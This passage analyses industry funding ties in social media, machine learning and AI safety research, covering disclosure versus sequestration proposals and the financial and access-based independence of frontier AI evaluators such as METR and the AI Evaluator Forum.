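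Only 21% of the authors had an industry tie. The share of articles with ties is much higher, partly because authors with ties publish often in these journals. Those with three or more articles in the collection were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration.

Industrial selection could produce this pattern, but so could companies seeking out scientists who were already well known. Articles with industry ties also received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news coverage and policy documents. The companies' data, their publicity or the authors' existing reputations might each explain the difference.

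### The estimate that 80% of papers had a tie

The study also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. In total, 194 of the 295 articles (66%) had at least one author or editor with such a tie.

Journals rarely name their peer reviewers, but 49 of the articles named a total of 82, 29.9% of whom had a recent tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this rate to estimate how many of the other 101 articles had a tied reviewer, assuming two reviewers per article. The probability that neither reviewer has a tie is 0.701 × 0.701, or 49%, so about 51 of the 101 articles should have had at least one tied reviewer. Adding these to the 194 gives 245, or 83% of the total. The study's own estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%.

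The calculation assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as those who agreed to be named. Senior scientists may be more willing to sign their reviews and also have more ties, or people with ties may prefer to stay anonymous. If anonymous reviewers had ties at half the assumed rate, the total would be 75%, and at one and a half times the rate it would be 90%. The estimate does not change very much because two-thirds of the articles already had a known tie.

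Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that no more than one in five of these articles is likely to be "independent of industry influence", but they measured ties rather than their effects. An article by entirely independent authors counts as tied to industry if one of its reviewers had recently written a paper with a Google employee. Nobody knows how many of the tied reviewers let those ties affect their judgement.

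### Users and platforms

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by the earlier work they cited, to see whether industry ties affected the topics studied. In the groups on mental health, social networks and political behaviour, the share of articles with ties was close to the overall rate. It was higher than expected in the group on misinformation sharing, which often involved experiments on people sharing false headlines. Ties were sparse in the group on platform dynamics, which dealt more with the structure and behaviour of networks.

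This pattern is consistent with company money drawing researchers towards users and away from the platforms, but doesn't prove it. The authors say they can't tell whether ties changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them. The subject of the research might also affect who forms ties, since someone who models networks mathematically may need less help from a company than someone running an experiment on its users, whatever they find. Counting topics also wouldn't reveal whether an article on misinformation was harsh about Facebook.

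The more independent group's articles earned about twice as many citations each as those on misinformation sharing, so other scientists do not seem to have ignored them. But there were far fewer of them, as would be expected if funding were short.

Two of the study's four authors declare past connections to technology companies in the paper. Jevin West was listed on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money, and he and Carl Bergstrom belong to a research centre that has taken funding from Microsoft. The team did not release its data because it could not hide the identities of the people in it, so outsiders can't check which ties it counted.

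### Replies from researchers who worked with Meta

Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who worked with Meta on research into the 2020 election, had already answered similar accusations in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), a letter to PNAS. They deny that they gave industry partners control over how the research coded its variables, and they reject the suggestion that the work was part of an effort to absolve the platforms of responsibility. They agree that companies have too much power over access to data. In 2009, long before the Meta project, Lazer and others had warned of a future in which "a privileged set of academic researchers" presided over private data that nobody else could check.

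Both have disclosed ties to Meta in a statement published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Each had attended an event where Meta paid for food, travel or lodging, and González-Bailón had also received direct research funding from a related company. These ties do not make their letter wrong, and the two know better than their critics what happened during the project.

The critics' response, *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, points out that Meta used "break glass" measures while the project was collecting data. These measures changed its algorithm to reduce polarisation, and none of the original publications explicitly mentioned them. If the algorithm was less polarising than usual in those weeks, a finding that it did little harm might not apply at other times. The researchers' independence would not solve this problem, because they could analyse the data honestly and still be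 studying a platform that Meta had temporarily altered.

### Social impact in machine learning papers

Hagendorff and Meding reached a more favourable view of industry's role in machine learning research. They sorted papers from three leading conferences by the authors' affiliations and searched them for words connected with social impact, such as "privacy", "security", "fairness" and "ethics". They concluded that industry papers were "not lagging behind" academic ones, although the share containing at least one of these words was 3.1 percentage points lower for industry, with an error range from almost zero to 6 points. The share for papers with both industry and academic authors was almost exactly the same as for academic papers.

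So company researchers were nearly as likely as academics to use this vocabulary, and they did not ignore social questions altogether. But the search did not show what they wrote about those questions. A paper on making facial recognition more secure would count the same as one arguing for a ban. The search also included bibliographies, so a paper could count because it cited a single title containing "privacy". And it matched parts of words, so a paper on photographing transparent objects would count because of "transparency".

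The comparison is also a weak test of whether funding affects research, because between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers thanked a company in their acknowledgements. If company money affects what academics write, it would have affected some of the academic papers too, making the two groups look more alike.

The results on prominence are similar to those for social media. Industry papers received more citations than academic ones in every year. Companies also took up two fashionable subjects, "adversarial" methods and "reinforcement" learning, about two years before academics did. Hagendorff and Meding see this as evidence that companies drive scientific progress, but add that companies may simply hire academics who are already successful. If academics do follow the companies' lead, industry can influence their choice of topics without funding them.

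### How to test for cause

A before-and-after study of a company's grant programme could separate these explanations. Researchers would compare the papers of applicants who narrowly won a grant in a given year with those of applicants who narrowly lost, covering the five years before the decision and the five years after. Readers who did not know who had won would record each paper's topic, whether it examined the company's products and whether it criticised them.

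Winners and losers near the cut-off should have been much alike before the funding. If the winners then moved away from awkward topics or softened their conclusions, the money probably caused the change. If their work stayed the same but they published more and got better jobs, the money had made them more prominent without changing their views. Comparing the earlier papers of all the winners with those of all the losers would show whether the company had favoured a particular kind of researcher.

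Companies usually announce only the winners, so such a study would need their lists of rejected applicants, with each applicant's scores. It could still underestimate the effect, because a professor who fails to win a Google grant and then makes her next proposal more agreeable to Google would be counted as unaffected by the money.

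## Disclosure, separation and the independence of AI safety researchers

Universities and journals can ask researchers to disclose their funding and affiliations publicly so that readers can weigh them. They can also impose sequestration, which means removing or sharply limiting the financial relationships between an industry and the people who study its effects. Abdalla and Abdalla propose both, and treat disclosure as a start.

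### What the paper proposes

The Grey Hoodie Project lists four steps that academics could take immediately. First, every researcher would post a complete funding history online, including all past affiliations. Missing information was the biggest obstacle to the paper's own survey. Second, universities would publish their positions on whether technology companies may fund individual researchers. Third, people in AI ethics would debate whether their field should seek outside money. Fourth, computer scientists would recruit "antagonistic thinkers", people who openly disagree with them.

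Mohamed Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that if a university published its position on corporate funding, it would have to defend it. One possible position is that companies may give money to a department or a national funding body but not to a named professor. Individual professors would then have no sponsor to please, though their departments still might.

The larger proposal is to move AI ethics out of computer science into a separate department with a stricter code. Companies could still pay for technical research, but anyone studying how their technology affects society would have to be financially independent of them. Abdalla compared this with bioethics, which he said no longer shares a department with biology or medicine. Members of the new department could have no relationship with the companies. Abdalla did not claim to meet that standard, since he had interned at Google.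 The paper's acknowledgements also disclose funding he received from the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry.

Deciding who qualified would be hard. If past ties counted, only one of the 33 ethics professors whose ties the survey established could join. If only current ties counted, many more could, but "The Grey Hoodie Project" also raises concerns about the lasting effect of exposure to a company's view of ethics.

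The boundary between technical and social research is also blurred. A computer scientist who measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice is both doing technical work and studying a product's effect on society. Much of AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, combines the two in this way.

### Disclosure or separation

Abdalla and Abdalla write that people in public health policy see disclosure only as a way to show that a problem exists. The paper takes the idea of sequestration from Daniel Goldberg, who argued in *Public Health Ethics* in 2019 that it should come before disclosure and management.

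A reader who learns that Google paid for a study still has to guess how much less to trust it. If the money slanted the analysis, she can check the methods more closely. But the money may instead have affected which questions researchers asked or whose careers prospered, and the paper itself may still be sound. Disclosures on individual articles can't correct for this industrial selection. Disclosure also depends on authors reporting their ties, which many in the social media study had not done.

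Still, disclosure is cheap and doesn't stop anyone's research. A department that barred company ties would need the same information to enforce its rule.

Separation costs much more. Abdalla told Williams that whoever acts first is most likely to suffer, because they lose money that everyone else keeps taking. He suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities. If they all joined at once, none would fall behind, and if the body chose which professors to fund, a company could no longer pick its own. Abdalla thought this possible but said "I'm not an optimist", and he expected resistance from senior computer scientists with industry ties.

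A professor who gives up a Google grant usually has to find another funder, which will have its own interests. When the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, published work critical of Google's academic funding, Google questioned it on the grounds that Oracle, another technology company, had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla point out the irony that Google was accepting their argument about funding, but the argument also applies to Google's critics.

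Access to company systems is a harder problem than funding. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do good have to accept a conflict of interest. They think smart legislation could force companies to give unaffiliated researchers access. Without such a law, strict separation could mean that only a company's own staff can study its most important systems.

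### One student under five rules

Journals have settled on disclosure, but they differ on how many years it should cover. As of 2025, the ACL conferences did not require conflict-of-interest statements.

Suppose a doctoral student in AI safety submits a paper in December 2026. She interned at an AI company from June to August 2022, and the company gave her free access to its models in 2025. Her current fellowship comes from a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in AI companies.

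| Rule | 2022 internship | Free model access in 2025 | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, three years | Too old | Recent enough, if the journal counts free access | Name the foundation |
| PNAS, four years | Too old by about four months | Recent enough, if the journal counts free access | Name the foundation |
| Science, five years | Declare | Recent enough, if the journal counts free access | Name the foundation |
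| The paper's full-history rule | List permanently | List, if free access counts as funding | Name the foundation |
| Sequestration | No new internships; the old one might disqualify her | Refuse it | Refuse it, if the rule extends to money from shareholders |

Any influence the internship has on her is the same wherever she sends the paper. But she would have to declare it at Science and not at PNAS, unless she had submitted to PNAS in July. A full history avoids these inconsistencies, but it also lists a summer job from years ago beside a current grant, and readers have to work out which matters.

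Free access is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. Some reporting checklists now cover model access and computing credits, which would resolve the uncertainty in the table. The fellowship is the most difficult of the three cases because every disclosure rule would require naming the foundation, but not stating that its endowment rises and falls with the value of AI companies. The student might not know this herself, so the foundation would have to publish its holdings.

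Under sequestration, she could look for a publicly funded fellowship and either pay the ordinary price for access or study models that anyone can download. Readers would then have less reason to doubt her. But if her question was about a model the company had not released, she could not do the research.

### Who pays the evaluators

Organisations that test AI models for danger face the same difficulties, and governments and the public may rely on their findings. In September 2026 the leaders of several companies building the most advanced models called for "pacing the frontier" of AI development. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the planned first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to a company's work similar to that of its employees.

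Later that month the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how this should work. The letter's signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control and have funding that would continue even if their report were unflattering.

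These terms appear to let an evaluator accept a fixed fee from the company it examines, which Abdalla and Abdalla's standard of financial independence would not allow.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of social media research, objected that the Forum's members did not look independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between the members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, a Forum member, and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a funder in that movement. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies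 were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but, like the counts of academics' ties, it can't show what effect they had. Someone who left OpenAI may have left because she distrusted it. He anticipates this objection and answers that his concern is the structure, including whether the public can trust it. That is a fair concern about a body whose letter rests on the value of independence, but it sets a demanding standard, because few people who know how to test an advanced AI system have never worked for, or taken money from, anyone in this network.

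METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has stricter funding rules than the map suggests. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from other donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR appears to have tightened its rule on employee donations, since its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier policy in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* of accepting gifts from such employees, within limits, if they were not senior decision-makers.

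METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. Bak-Coleman has this kind of indirect link in mind. He quotes METR's test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment if METR published the full details. METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment, but Bak-Coleman extends it to METR's donors. METR's ban on employee donations suggests that it also thinks a donor's job can matter.

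A dispute over the United Nations that September also concerned donors. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that a UN panel on AI had close ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

If neither companies nor wealthy donors are suited to distributing the money, someone else has to do it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators,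 because companies now either test their own systems or choose who does.

Both plans resemble Abdalla's central body, and both could stop an evaluator from depending on the one company it was examining. But the Council for Tobacco Research was also a common fund, and the industry's lawyers chose many of its projects. A fund for AI evaluation would need to prevent companies from having a say in who the evaluators are and from withdrawing their money after a bad report.

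### Access and future jobs

An evaluator can refuse a company's money much more easily than its cooperation. METR uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models), and Barnes named free access as a source of conflicting incentives. For deeper investigations, METR also needs documents and conversations with staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much control a company can have over what an outside assessor publishes. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended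 on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities often have limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even the best outside assessments lack practices that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of private information by auditors. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

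An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the process, for example by leading METR to offer companies a "silent exit option". No funding statement would reveal that kind of pressure. METR's description of it is a good example of useful disclosure, though it doesn't remove the pressure.

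A company can also offer future employment. After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Transluce, the evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum, dates the standard to December 2025 on its *Governance* page. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) was not reassured. One question in the standard's checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or is about to join it could answer no.

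In one real case he gives, a person who worked on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the employment question was still no. That answer would not have revealed the talks, but METR disclosed them itself, and its disclosures are his source. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered the company, and the report's checklist did not mention his old job.

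AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover both cases. A conscientious evaluator might therefore disclose more than the checklist requires. But people tend to answer only the questions they are given, and it would be simple to add a period for past employment and a question about job talks. Removing the evaluator from the assessment would go further than either change, but the assessment would lose someone with the right skills.

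Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. This stake could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, since Anthropic is a competitor and might gain from a harsh report.

### Which way the money pushes

Tobacco companies wanted research that made cigarettes look safer, and no large group of their executives asked for help in slowing cigarette production. It is harder to say what AI companies want from safety research, because some of them publicise the dangers themselves. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people at companies building advanced AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter in July 2026 seeking ways to slow automated AI development.

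Such warnings may be sincere, but they may also make a company's products look powerful or encourage rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A study could therefore suit a funder whether it found AI extremely dangerous or manageable.

The critics of safety evaluators disagree in the same way. Bak-Coleman describes the claim that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank". A reader who agrees with him may suspect that donors worried about extinction are paying for exaggeration, although his own hypothetical example of bias is an evaluator who goes easy on a company to get a job there. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that people close to AI companies become less cautious about the risk, and that evaluators let the companies carry on until someone proves a particular system dangerous, when the companies ought to prove it safe.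 A commenter on the post replied that evaluators' work had helped to get regulations passed.

Both complaints could be right, but about different kinds of work. A report that a company's safeguards failed is bad for that company, whatever its chief executive believes about extinction, so an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to soften it. But when a researcher forecasts how dangerous AI will be in ten years, a reader who knows all the researcher's funders might still not know which answer those funders would prefer.
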